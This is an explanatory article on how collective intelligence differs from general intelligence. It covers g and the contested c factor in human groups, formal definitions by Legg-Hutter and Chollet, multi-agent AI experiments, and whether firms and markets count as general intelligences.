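# Collective intelligence and general intelligence: what separates them, and how to tell them apart in AI systems

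## What do "collective intelligence" and "general intelligence" mean?

A group has collective intelligence if it can solve problems better than its members would working apart. Ant colonies show it when they choose a nest site, as do flocks of pigeons when they find their way home more efficiently than a lone bird. General intelligence is the ability to perform and learn across very different kinds of tasks, including new ones. Humans are the usual example.

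"Collective" and "general" describe different properties of a system. "Collective" means that the system is made up of members that could each act alone. "General" refers to the range of things the system can do. A group can therefore be excellent at one task and useless at every other, while a single mind can be passable at thousands.

The difference now matters in practice because engineers build groups out of AI programs. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. A multi-agent system is a set of agents (systems that perceive, reason and act to achieve goals) that share a setting and affect one another, often by exchanging messages.

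### Better than whom?

"Better than its members" leaves open which comparison to make. IEEE's *Collective Intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body, sets the group against what individual members could achieve independently. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, turns this into an inequality:

$$g(f_1,\dots,f_n,\mathcal{I}) > \max_i f_i(x)$$

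Here $f_i(x)$ is what member $i$ produces alone on task $x$, and $g$ is what the group produces under the interaction structure $\mathcal{I}$, which is roughly who reads whose output. The group has to beat its best member. Adding or improving members does not guarantee this, since even a million agents work separately if they never read each other's output.

A group can beat its best member even if its members never interact, though. Suppose ten people each guess the length of a river and their errors are independent. The average of their guesses has a tenth of the variance of a single guess, by a rule that Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, so it may well be more accurate than the best guess. IEEE calls such cases the "wisdom of crowds" and distinguishes them from deeper ones, in which interaction produces knowledge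 that no member held before.

So the more demanding baseline is the same members working separately, with their answers pooled in some simple way. Discussion and division of labour add something only if the group does better than that baseline. They do not always help, and groupthink and the suppression of dissent can make a group perform worse than its best member.

### Four systems, two questions

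| | Narrow: one kind of task | General: many kinds, including new ones |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | Chess engine | Person |
| **A collective** | Prediction market | Research institute |

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing but play chess. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

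A person belongs in the opposite column for the same reason. People learn the piano and linear algebra, which no ancestor needed in order to survive. They also do it with one memory and, more or less, one line of reasoning. ("More or less" because one old view in AI, which Marvin Minsky championed in *The Society of Mind*, treats a mind as a large collection of special-purpose programs.)

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. The market is collective in the full sense because the price can combine information that no single trader has in full. It is also very narrow, since it only produces a number for a question somebody else wrote and cannot draft a legal agreement or design an experiment. Every human trader in the market is generally intelligent, so a group with generally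 intelligent members is not necessarily generally intelligent itself.

The research institute divides its work among specialists and can take up a field it has not worked in before. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, uses the modern research institution as its example of a body that handles interdisciplinary problems too large for any polymath. The institute's place in the table is the least certain of the four, because the general intelligence may belong only to the people it employs and not to the institute itself.

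Both axes are matters of degree. The table also depends on having a way to tell a general system from a narrow one, and researchers have proposed several that conflict.

### Generality as a correlation between tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. The statistical factor behind this tendency is called g. To estimate it, a researcher gives many people many tests, computes the correlation between every pair of tests, and finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between people. This combination typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

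Researchers have replicated the correlation between test scores many times, but Krakauer separates this finding from the claim that g is a single mental capacity that causes it. Critics since Godfrey Thomson in 1916 have pointed out that scores will correlate without such a capacity if each test draws on a sample of many small abilities and the samples overlap.

The same statistics work on AI models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Krakauer found that one factor explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Both figures are above the human range, but they don't show that language models are more general than people. Developers build each model to improve on the last, so later models tend to do better on every benchmark,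 which raises the correlations. Models also learn from much the same text. Within shorter periods, Krakauer's figure fell from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% once models specialised for reasoning arrived. The 64% figure is based on only four models, so it is at most a hint.

For deciding whether a particular firm or AI system is general, g has a more basic drawback: it is a fact about a population of test-takers. One system on its own has no correlations between systems to analyse. (Psychologists have run the analysis on many groups at once, and the proposed equivalent for groups is the c factor.)

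The choice of tests also limits g. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) compares g with physical fitness. Scores for running, swimming and sit-ups would correlate across people and yield a "physical g", but even the fittest athlete could not survive on the surface of Venus. Intelligence tests, like these fitness tests, include only tasks that humans can do.

### Generality as a score over all environments

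Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any system. They condensed about seventy informal definitions into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then formalised each part of it.

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and so on without end. A chess game fits this pattern, and so does an exam or a bet on coin tosses. The agent's score is

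$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of play. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a typical random string of that length has no short program.

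The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with each extra bit in the environment's description. An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. The weights cannot all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data.

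Deep Blue scores low on this measure because it earns a high reward in one environment of small weight and almost nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions brought reward after which observations, because that learner picks up simple patterns in nearly every environment.

The formula is a definition that nobody can use directly as a test, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on a practical substitute and acknowledged that building one is not straightforward. The ranking of agents can also change with the reference computer used to measure program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection. It welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many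 environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. If this objection is right, intelligence can still be defined by performance across many environments, but the particular score the formula gives is not justified.

### A firm behind a single channel

The formula doesn't refer to what goes on inside the agent. Legg and Hutter allow $\pi$ to be an algorithm or a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. The philosopher Ned Block's objection is that a gigantic look-up table of prepared answers could appear intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that the table's inner workings would not matter if it did well across a huge range of environments.

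The formula applies equally to groups. A firm that receives every observation through one inbox, deliberates however it likes, and sends out one action at a time would get a score just as a person would, and an outsider could compare that score with each employee's. On this account, a collective can be generally intelligent.

Applying Legg and Hutter's definition to a collective has two drawbacks. They deliberately leave computing resources out of the definition, so a firm of ten thousand may outscore one employee simply because it has more people, and the score would not show whether the organisation added anything. The formula also assumes a single stream of reward, but a firm's shareholders and staff want different things, and traders in a prediction market try to profit at each other's expense. Somebody therefore has to decide what the collective is trying to achieve before it can be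 scored.

### Generality as efficiency in learning

Chollet thinks that measures of performance don't capture intelligence, because developers can give a system skill at almost any task by building in knowledge of it or supplying unlimited training data. His example is a program that stores past situations and responds to a new one by repeating the action stored with the most similar entry. With enough data, it could master any video game, but it could handle almost nothing unlike its data.

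He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

In Chollet's formal definition, an "intelligent system" produces a "skill program", which then faces new situations on its own. Deep Blue looks like a skill program in this sense, and the intelligence lay in the engineers who wrote it. Chollet also distinguishes situations new to the system from those new to both the system and its developer, and notes that the distinction vanishes if the developer counts as part of the system. By the same reasoning, Deep Blue is narrow on its own but more general when grouped with its engineers,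 so how general a collective is depends on where we draw its boundary.

Chollet also rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence for all possible minds. He treats general intelligence as a spectrum tied to a scope of tasks, and argues that the human scope is the only one researchers can sensibly use at present. To measure it, he proposed ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles that assume only knowledge close to what humans are born with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that such a benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

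The two accounts disagree about look-up tables. Legg and Hutter would give a sufficiently vast table a very high score, whereas Chollet would credit its skill to whoever supplied the entries. A firm that keeps a specialist for every conceivable task is the social version of that table, and it enters a new trade by hiring people who already practise it. Most of the dispute about collectives is over whether this is generality or only access to the right specialists.

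### Setting the bar above the crowd

Genewein and colleagues use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) to mean one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. They say they set the bar for ASI this high to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives. A single ASI might itself consist of millions of copies running in parallel.

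The comparison is between an ASI and the best that a large, well-coordinated group of people could achieve, whether through one outstanding member or a team of ideal size. An example is tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is limited to that of 2010 because people with unlimited technology could match any ASI by first building one.

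This works well enough for the most capable systems. If a system outperforms every human individual and every human group, its internal organisation does not affect the label. The approach doesn't help with AGI, which is measured against one ordinary person. A competent firm already outperforms one ordinary person at many tasks, and a network of narrow AI agents might do so too, an idea called patchwork AGI. At that level, someone still has to decide whether the network is a general intelligence or a well-organised set of narrow ones.

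### What a person has that a crowd may lack

Four candidate criteria could settle such cases. Transfer and self-correction concern what a system can do, while integration of information and unity of goals concern whether those abilities belong to a single system.

Transfer means doing better in one domain because of what was learned in another. For example, a physicist who moves into finance brings modelling habits learned in physics. A firm that assigns each job to someone who already knows how to do it can handle many kinds of work without transfer. From outside, this can look the same as transfer until a task arrives that is new to everyone on the staff.

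Self-correction is finding and repairing one's own errors without being told the right answer, as when an author rereads a proof and fixes a mistake in it. A group seems well suited to this because a second reader may catch what the first missed. But members who make the same mistake will agree with each other about it.

Integration means combining facts that different members hold. Pilgrim and colleagues observe that a flock has more senses and more memory than any pigeon, but that one bird's brain cannot work directly on what another bird knows. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, measured how much integration can matter for AI, using a puzzle with twelve possible answers and sixteen clue cards that no agent could solve from its own cards alone. The agents recorded their clues, a rule checked each record against the card, and the valid records went into one shared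 table. When three agents held two cards each, the group was right 26% of the time. When four agents held four cards each, so that the table covered all sixteen clues, the group was right every time.

That group, running on a small language model, beat a much larger model by 58 percentage points. The larger model had the same cards and the same number of calls but no shared table. The puzzle is artificial, and Han expects the advantage to disappear when a strong model can assemble the evidence directly. Still, the experiment shows that a group can have all the facts it needs and be unable to use them.

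Unity of goals is the hardest of the four to define. Members may want different things, or may leave the work to others. Pilgrim and colleagues describe how animals that travel together average their preferences when they disagree slightly about direction, and follow a leader or split up when they disagree strongly. Some human organisations are more unified. Genewein and colleagues, drawing on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, describe group agents, which are collectives with beliefs and aims that may differ from those of any member. Collective intelligence does not require a group agent, since trading in a market can produce a good price while every trader pursues only private profit. However, somebody else has to decide which question such a market should price next.

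## Do human groups have a general ability of their own?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Until fairly recently, most researchers who studied teams doubted that the same was true of groups. According to *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), they thought a team's performance depends on the task and the situation, so a team that is good at writing intelligence reports may be poor at drafting a strategy.

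Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) challenged this view in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They reported that a single factor, which they called c, underlay small groups' scores on a wide variety of tasks, and that it was only weakly related to the members' intelligence. If both claims hold, a group can have a general ability that is more than the sum of its members' abilities. *Superminds Test* later based its evaluation of AI agents on this result.

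### How researchers extract c

The method is the same as for g, with groups in place of people. The researcher puts the scores in a table with one row per group and one column per task. The tasks have different units, such as ideas listed or words typed, so the researcher converts each score into standard deviations above or below the average group. The researcher then correlates every pair of columns, which gives ten correlations for five tasks.

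Finally, the researcher looks for the weighted sum of task scores that spreads the groups out the most:

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j z_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j^2 = 1$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is group $i$'s standardised score on task $j$, $k$ is the number of tasks, and $w_j$ is the weight on task $j$. The variance of $c_i$ divided by $k$ is the share of all the variance that the first factor explains. If every pair of tasks has the same positive correlation $r$, that share is

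$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

Woolley and colleagues' first study used five tasks with an average correlation of .28. The formula predicts that the first factor would explain 42% of the variance, and they reported 43%. Even five completely unrelated tasks would give 20%, and chance would push the figure higher in a small sample. They estimated that a factor had to explain about 28% to stand out from noise. When they left out the variance peculiar to each task, the first factor explained 31%. With a correlation of .28, a group's score on one task accounts for only about 8% of the differences between groups on another.

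The calculation starts from correlations, so it can't show what causes them. Scores would correlate if some groups coordinate better than others, but also if some have cleverer members, try harder, or contain one person who does most of the work. *Collective Intelligence in Humans* (2012), a literature review, mentions a proposal by Woodley and Bell that c is largely personality at the level of the group. To support the case for a distinct group ability, c must therefore also predict performance on tasks outside the original set, and predict it better than members' intelligence does.

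### The 2010 experiments

Woolley and colleagues ran two studies with 699 people. In the first, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. Their tasks included solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer. The groups' c scores correlated with their checkers results at .52. The correlation for members' average intelligence was .18, too weak to distinguish from zero with only 40 groups.

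The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, and the first factor explained 44% of the variance. The final task was an architectural design problem. Sixty-three people also did this task alone, and their individual intelligence predicted their results (r = .33). Among the groups, c significantly predicted the result, but members' average intelligence did not. This suggests that working in a group changes which abilities matter on the same task.

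Across both studies, c had these correlations:

| Property of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | .15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | .19 |
| Proportion of women | .23 |
| Average social sensitivity | .26 |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −.41 |

Social sensitivity here means a score on the "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test, in which people see only the eye region of a face and choose the mental state it expresses. The figure for speaking turns comes from a subset of groups whose members wore badges that recorded who spoke. Groups in which a few people dominated the conversation had lower c. Groups with more women seemed to have higher c largely because women scored higher on social sensitivity. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

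With 192 groups, each correlation in this table has a margin of error of roughly .14 either way, so the data can't show that social sensitivity matters more than having one very clever member. Random assignment also makes intelligence a weaker predictor, because the average intelligence of randomly assembled trios varies much less than the intelligence of individuals. Average intelligence would differ more between firms that recruit selectively.

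Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, found that the eyes test predicted c equally well in groups that communicated only by text and could not see each other. The test must therefore measure something broader than reading faces. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a study of pairs, adds that the test is poor at distinguishing between people without a relevant clinical condition, because most of them score near the top.

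### Members' intelligence: 2% or 80%?

The sharpest challenge came from Bates and Gupta (2017). According to Rowe and colleagues, the pair tested 106 groups in Britain and India and found that members' average IQ accounted for over 80% of the differences in group scores. The corresponding figure from the 2010 paper is about 2%, based on a correlation of .15. Bates and Gupta also found a general factor, which explained about half the variance in one of their studies, but they saw no need to distinguish it from the members' own intelligence.

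The choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap, because c seems to depend more on members' IQ when the group's tasks resemble an IQ test. Bates and Gupta's groups filled in missing letters, produced words and completed visual patterns, much as people do in an individual IQ test. Woolley's groups also brainstormed and made moral judgements. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports both a strong and a weak correlation with IQ in a single sample of 29 student groups. Average IQ correlated at .69 with the groups' scores on visual patterns, but at only .24 with their total over five tasks.

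c predicts group performance on tasks outside the test to some extent, but the evidence that it predicts better than average IQ is weak. Rowe, Hattie and Hester pooled eight samples with 857 groups and found that c correlated at .26 with performance on later tasks. In the five samples that allowed a comparison, average IQ correlated at only .06. However, three earlier meta-analyses of group performance put the correlation with average IQ at .28, and all but one of the studies behind the .26 figure came from Woolley and her collaborators.

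### One factor or several?

Crede and Howardson (2017) raised a different objection in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*. They reanalysed six samples and concluded that no general factor explained much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. Some tasks barely correlated with the others, and a few correlated negatively. Based on the loadings from Woolley's first study, which measure how strongly performance on each task correlates with c, c accounts for about half of the differences between groups on visual puzzles and on typing, but only 10% on brainstorming and 13% on moral judgement.

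Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that their critics had misread this evidence. Crede and Howardson had also suggested that members' effort and ability might inflate the correlations, but Woolley and colleagues argued that the data don't support this. Rowe, Hattie and Hester offer further support for c by comparing it with g. Across eight samples, c accounted for about 30% of the differences on the average task, well below the 50% that some statisticians require of a factor. But g also accounted for 30% when 85 students took an ordinary four-part IQ test, so rejecting c for its weak loadings would mean rejecting g in that sample too.

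Studies that don't find the factor at all are harder to answer. Barlow and Dennis gave 86 online groups four tasks: brainstorming, choosing between candidates, negotiating a shared plan, and a more complex task that needed some of each. The researchers first recruited 91 people to check that individual intelligence mattered to these tasks, according to LSE Business Review's account for general readers, *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017). Yet the groups' scores on the complex task correlated with their scores on the other three at only .02, .01 and .15. Online communication alone can't be the reason, since Engel and colleagues found a first factor that explained 41% of the variance in groups that communicated only by text.

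*Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams* (Graf, Gimpel and Barlow) pooled 13 studies with 745 teams and sorted the tasks into five types, such as generating ideas and resolving conflicts of interest. The pooled correlations between types ranged from −.17 to .17 and averaged about zero. The first factor explained 17% of the variance. By comparison, it would explain 20% if the five tasks were uncorrelated and no adjustment were made for task-specific variance. A three-factor model fitted better, with factors for creativity, conflict resolution and execution.

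This result is hard to reconcile with the individual studies. Rowe, Hattie and Hester counted 171 correlations between group tasks in 12 largely overlapping samples, and 163 were positive. Graf and colleagues adjusted for whether teams met in person or online and described their results as initial, so the near-zero average may be partly due to their statistical model. A later review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues found a general factor across well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles and numerical problems, but several factors across tasks that involve planning, creativity or conflict. That would explain why Bates and Gupta found a strong factor and Barlow and Dennis found almost none.

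### The 2021 reply and what followed

The main reply to the critics is a meta-analysis by members of the original team and their collaborators, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021). It combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The average correlation between tasks was .27, and the factor explained 44% of the variance, almost exactly as in 2010. The factor also predicted results on tasks outside the test.

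The best predictor of c was how the group collaborated, which was about twice as important as individual skill, according to a university news release, *Collective intelligence can be predicted and quantified, new study finds* (2021). Individual skill came second, ahead of the group's composition. This gives individual skill a larger role than the 2010 abstract did, which did not list members' intelligence among the main correlates of c. The 2021 result only ranks predictors, so it does not prove that a group would raise its c by changing how its members collaborate.

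The meta-analysis is large, but as Rowe, Hattie and Munro point out, it covers only studies that used the team's own set of tests and leaves out most of the conflicting published work. It shows that the result is repeatable with those tests, but leaves much of the dispute unsettled, because the dispute is largely about what happens with other tests.

The record of independent replication is poor. Of the 19 samples that Rowe, Hattie and Hester reviewed, only seven came from researchers without ties to Woolley. Every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. The failures were of two kinds. Barlow and Dennis found no convincing general factor, while Bates and Gupta found one and attributed it to IQ. Bates and Gupta's result counts against the claim that c is separate from members' intelligence, but it supports the claim that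 some groups are better than others at many things. Most of the studies on both sides were also too small to detect the effects being tested.

The 2024 experiment by Rowe and colleagues shows how much the answer depends on interpretation. Their 29 groups produced an average correlation of .26 between tasks, almost the same as in 2010. They nonetheless rejected a single factor because two factors fitted better, one covering visual patterns, brainstorming and memory, and the other covering vocabulary. They found no significant link between group scores and social sensitivity, speaking turns or the proportion of women.

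Neither conclusion is very secure. Both models fitted badly by the usual standards, and the advantage of two factors over one was small enough to be chance. The correlation with social sensitivity was .27, against .26 in the original, and it missed significance because there were only 29 groups. The findings on speaking turns and women did point the other way from the 2010 results, but they came from the same small sample. The stronger evidence against c is that no version of the group score predicted how well groups did on a survival exercise a few minutes later, even though the study had a good chance of detecting an effect as big as the one for checkers.

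Some of c's proponents have since moved towards a more complicated structure. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the same 22 studies and found that a hierarchy with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, explained the data better than other plausible models. This was especially true of established groups, whose members had had time to develop ways of thinking together. A general factor can sit on top of such a hierarchy, as it does in many accounts of individual intelligence. But the analysis reuses the team's own data, so it can't answer the complaint about independent replication.

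### How general are the tasks?

A typical c study gives groups of two to six people about six tasks and takes no more than an hour or two. Researchers usually choose the tasks from a scheme by the psychologist Joseph McGrath, which divides group work into generating, choosing, negotiating and executing. This makes the tests more varied than a set of puzzles. Rowe, Hattie and Hester object that the scheme is conceptual and that nobody has shown its categories correspond to different mental abilities. They also argue that a proper test of a general factor needs at least nine well-balanced tasks, which only two of the 19 samples had.

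*The Task Space* now gives researchers a better way to check how varied a test's tasks are. It places 102 tasks from research on teams in a space with many dimensions, so anyone can calculate how similar two tasks are. A c test made up of tasks that are far apart in that space would be much more convincing than one whose tasks researchers had only judged to be varied. But it would cover only tasks that a few people can finish in a laboratory. A group might do well on all of them and still be unable to run a hospital or develop a drug, which takes specialised knowledge, equipment and years of work.

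General intelligence also includes the ability to learn new kinds of tasks, but c is measured at one point in time. A few studies have tested whether it predicts learning, with mixed results. In the figures that Rowe, Hattie and Hester collected, c correlated at .58 with how quickly groups improved over ten rounds of a coordination game, and at .29 with how much teams of business students improved over four exams. For teams that played the video game *League of Legends*, c correlated at −.15 with the change over six months in how they detected and corrected errors. That correlation is unlikely to be noise, since the sample included 248 teams.

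Even the positive results concern improvement within one activity, and none of the nine later tasks in that meta-analysis tested transfer from one domain to another. A group could have a high c because its members listen to each other and divide the work sensibly, which would help with almost any short task. This ability is broadly useful, but a group can have it without learning anything new.

### Whose generality is it?

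Like g, c describes differences within a population, which limits what it can show about any one group. The group with the highest c in a sample outscored the other groups, but it may not have outscored its own best member or its members' pooled answers.

Pooling individual answers can set a high standard for a real group to beat. Rowe, Hattie and Hester describe an experiment in which Kosinski and colleagues had people take a visual pattern test individually, then formed imaginary groups and took the most common answer to each question as the group's answer. The individuals averaged an IQ of 122, and imaginary groups of twelve reached 145. Each question had eight options, so people who guessed scattered their votes while people who knew the answer agreed. A real group of twelve that scored 145 would have done no better by discussing the questions than by counting votes.

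The other limit is that every group in these studies consisted of people. Each member could already brainstorm, plan a shopping trip and judge a moral dilemma before joining, so the group's range of abilities came from its members, and c at most measures how well the group used that range. To attribute general intelligence to the group itself, researchers would need to find a group that can do kinds of task its members can't do separately, or that applies what it learned in one domain to another even as its members change. They can't observe either by studying the same three people in a laboratory for a few hours, whereas a firm may last for decades and replace its entire staff.

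## Are firms and markets already general intelligences?

A large firm designs products, negotiates contracts, fights lawsuits and runs warehouses, often long after its founders have gone. No single employee could do all of that, so firms look like an old example of general intelligence. Markets look like another, since they coordinate far more people than any firm and nobody runs them.

Several writers claim that firms and markets are literally general intelligences. Most of their arguments, though, are that firms and markets are intelligent, which is easier to show than that their intelligence is general.

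### The firm as an agent

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers makes the most direct case that corporations are intelligent agents. *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) starts from a standard textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation takes in information through its staff and acts by signing contracts, buying property or suing people. It also has goals and plans for reaching them. Kuipers places corporations in the same genus as unions, churches and governments.

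As evidence that a big firm is distinct from the people in it, Kuipers notes that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. He accepts that the event can also be described as a political fight among senior managers. He thinks both descriptions are right, because the fight was how the company reached a decision, much as neurons excite and inhibit each other until one signal dominates. A tiny company isn't distinct from its owner in this way, since it does whatever the owner does.

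This is a decent argument that some firms are agents in their own right, but the requirements for being an agent are minimal. A thermostat has a sensor and an actuator, and a chess engine has a goal and plans for reaching it. Whether a firm is a general intelligence depends on the range of things it can do.

The research group AI Impacts collects evidence of that kind in *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*. The group says a hospital treats more kinds of illness than any one person in it because specialists can each learn one part of the work and teach it to newcomers with little effort. The page also lists older experiments in which groups mostly beat individuals, with some exceptions. When people estimated an object's weight, averages over larger groups were more accurate, but in a game of twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs. Groups outperformed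 individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. Adding people seems to help most when their contributions can be added up or averaged, though the experiments involved groups far smaller than a firm.

### Machines that run on prices and forms

In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, Richard Danzig (2022), a former US Secretary of the Navy, groups markets with machines and with the bureaucracies of companies and governments. He argues that people invented all three to process more information than one mind can handle. Each reduces the world to a narrow kind of input, such as a pixel, a box on a form or a price, and then finds patterns in those inputs.

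Danzig calls such systems correlative rather than conceptual. He illustrates the difference with Johannes Kepler, who spent years finding that planets move in ellipses without knowing why, and Isaac Newton, who later explained it. Like Kepler, a market produces a result, the price, without a theory of what drives it. The lower levels of a bureaucracy follow rules in much the same way, though senior officials can add some conceptual thought. In 2022 Danzig held that machines were also limited to correlation and that only humans had insight into causes. That claim is out of date for AI systems, but his description of markets doesn't depend on it.

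Danzig defines intelligence loosely. He applies the word to systems that turn information into something more valuable by a process observers find opaque. He reasons that people call a fully understood process "just computation". Opacity is a poor criterion because it depends on how much the observer knows. The narrow inputs he identifies also count against generality, since an official who can only read forms cannot respond to anything the forms leave out.

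Markets are very general in one respect, however. Danzig notes that the same mechanism sets wages and the prices of wheat, cars and Rembrandts. Traders can start a market in a new commodity without changing how prices work.

### A tin shortage, with numbers

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of how prices work in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued against central planning. He pointed out that much of the knowledge an economy needs is about particular times and places. One shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and one manager knows about a machine that nobody is using. This knowledge can't reach a planner as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. The person on the spot must therefore make the decision, but that person also needs to know something about the rest of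 the economy, and Hayek asked how little would be enough.

He used tin as his example. He gave no figures, but some invented ones show the mechanism. Suppose that three manufacturers each use 10 tonnes of tin a week, that mines supply exactly 30 tonnes, and that tin costs $20 a kilogram. Each manufacturer has a price above which it would stop buying:

| Manufacturer | Alternative to tin | Stops buying above |
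|---|---|---|
| Food canner | Aluminium | $22 |
| Bearing maker | Another alloy | $27 |
| Solder maker | Nothing suitable | $60 |

A flood then closes a mine that produced 10 tonnes a week, leaving 20. The three manufacturers bid up the price until it passes $22, when the canner switches to aluminium. The other two use exactly 20 tonnes, so the price settles between $22 and $27. The tin goes to the two firms that would find it hardest to replace, which is probably what a planner with the whole table would have chosen. But no one in the example has seen the table, and the canner knows only its own costs and the prices of tin and aluminium.

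Suppose instead that the mine stays open, but a new electronics firm wants 10 tonnes a week and would pay up to $60. Demand is now 40 tonnes against a supply of 30. The price again rises past $22, the canner switches to aluminium, and the price of tin settles in the same range as before. The canner can't tell the two cases apart, and Hayek thought it "very significant" that the cause does not matter. The effects also reach people who have never bought tin, because the canner's orders raise the price of aluminium and a maker of window frames then has to use less of it.

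The price of tin reflects how scarce tin has become relative to other things, but not where, why or for how long. Hayek writes that the whole acts as one market because its members' "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap". He adds that prices bring about a solution that a single mind might conceivably have reached if it had all the information. This comparison strongly supports the view of anyone who wants to call the market an intelligence.

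Some of the information that prices discard does matter. A canner deciding whether to rebuild its production line would want to know whether the mine will reopen next month. Prices also reflect only what somebody pays for. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) call prices "lossy" summaries, meaning that nobody can recover the original detail from them, and point out that markets may leave out harms such as carbon emissions. A carbon tax can include that harm in the price, but a government has to impose the tax.

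### Does a market have a task?

Each participant in the tin market has a task. The canner wants cheap cans and the mine owner wants revenue, but neither is trying to allocate the world's tin efficiently. Hayek describes the economic problem as making the best use of resources for ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". On his account, the ends belong to people, who use the market to pursue them together.

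An economist can still score the market by comparing its allocation with the most efficient one, without assuming that the market is trying to be efficient. The choice of score also involves a judgement about what the market is for. The solder maker kept its tin because it was willing and able to pay. If a clinic with little money had needed tin more urgently, it would have gone without, and whether this counts as a mistake depends on that judgement.

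Besides lacking a goal, markets can't carry out every task that somebody sets them. A commenter on the AI Impacts page observes that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a well-traded asset market and have it design a nuclear reactor. Traders can value designs, but someone has to propose them first. A government could offer money for a reactor, and engineering firms would then produce one, but the engineers would do the designing, while the market would attract them and set their pay.

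In the ordinary sense, a market handles almost any subject but produces only prices and trades, so it is a narrow system with very wide application. This is true even if its prices improve as bad traders lose money and drop out. If every participating firm and worker also counted as part of the market, it could do anything people can do, but only because "the market" would then refer to most of humanity.

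Firms are a harder case, because a firm can pursue a goal and can design a reactor.

### Three ways to exceed a human mind

Critics of the corporate comparison take most of their vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed human intelligence, which the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* outlines. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at work that divides into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, just as humans can do things other animals can't.

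Firms come closest to the collective kind. AISafety.info, a Q&A site about AI risk, gives the example of a company that designs every part of a smartphone. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move. The site also suggests that ten thousand average physicists would not have come up with general relativity if Einstein had not. The claim about speed is plainly true, and the one about Einstein is a reasonable guess that nobody has tested.

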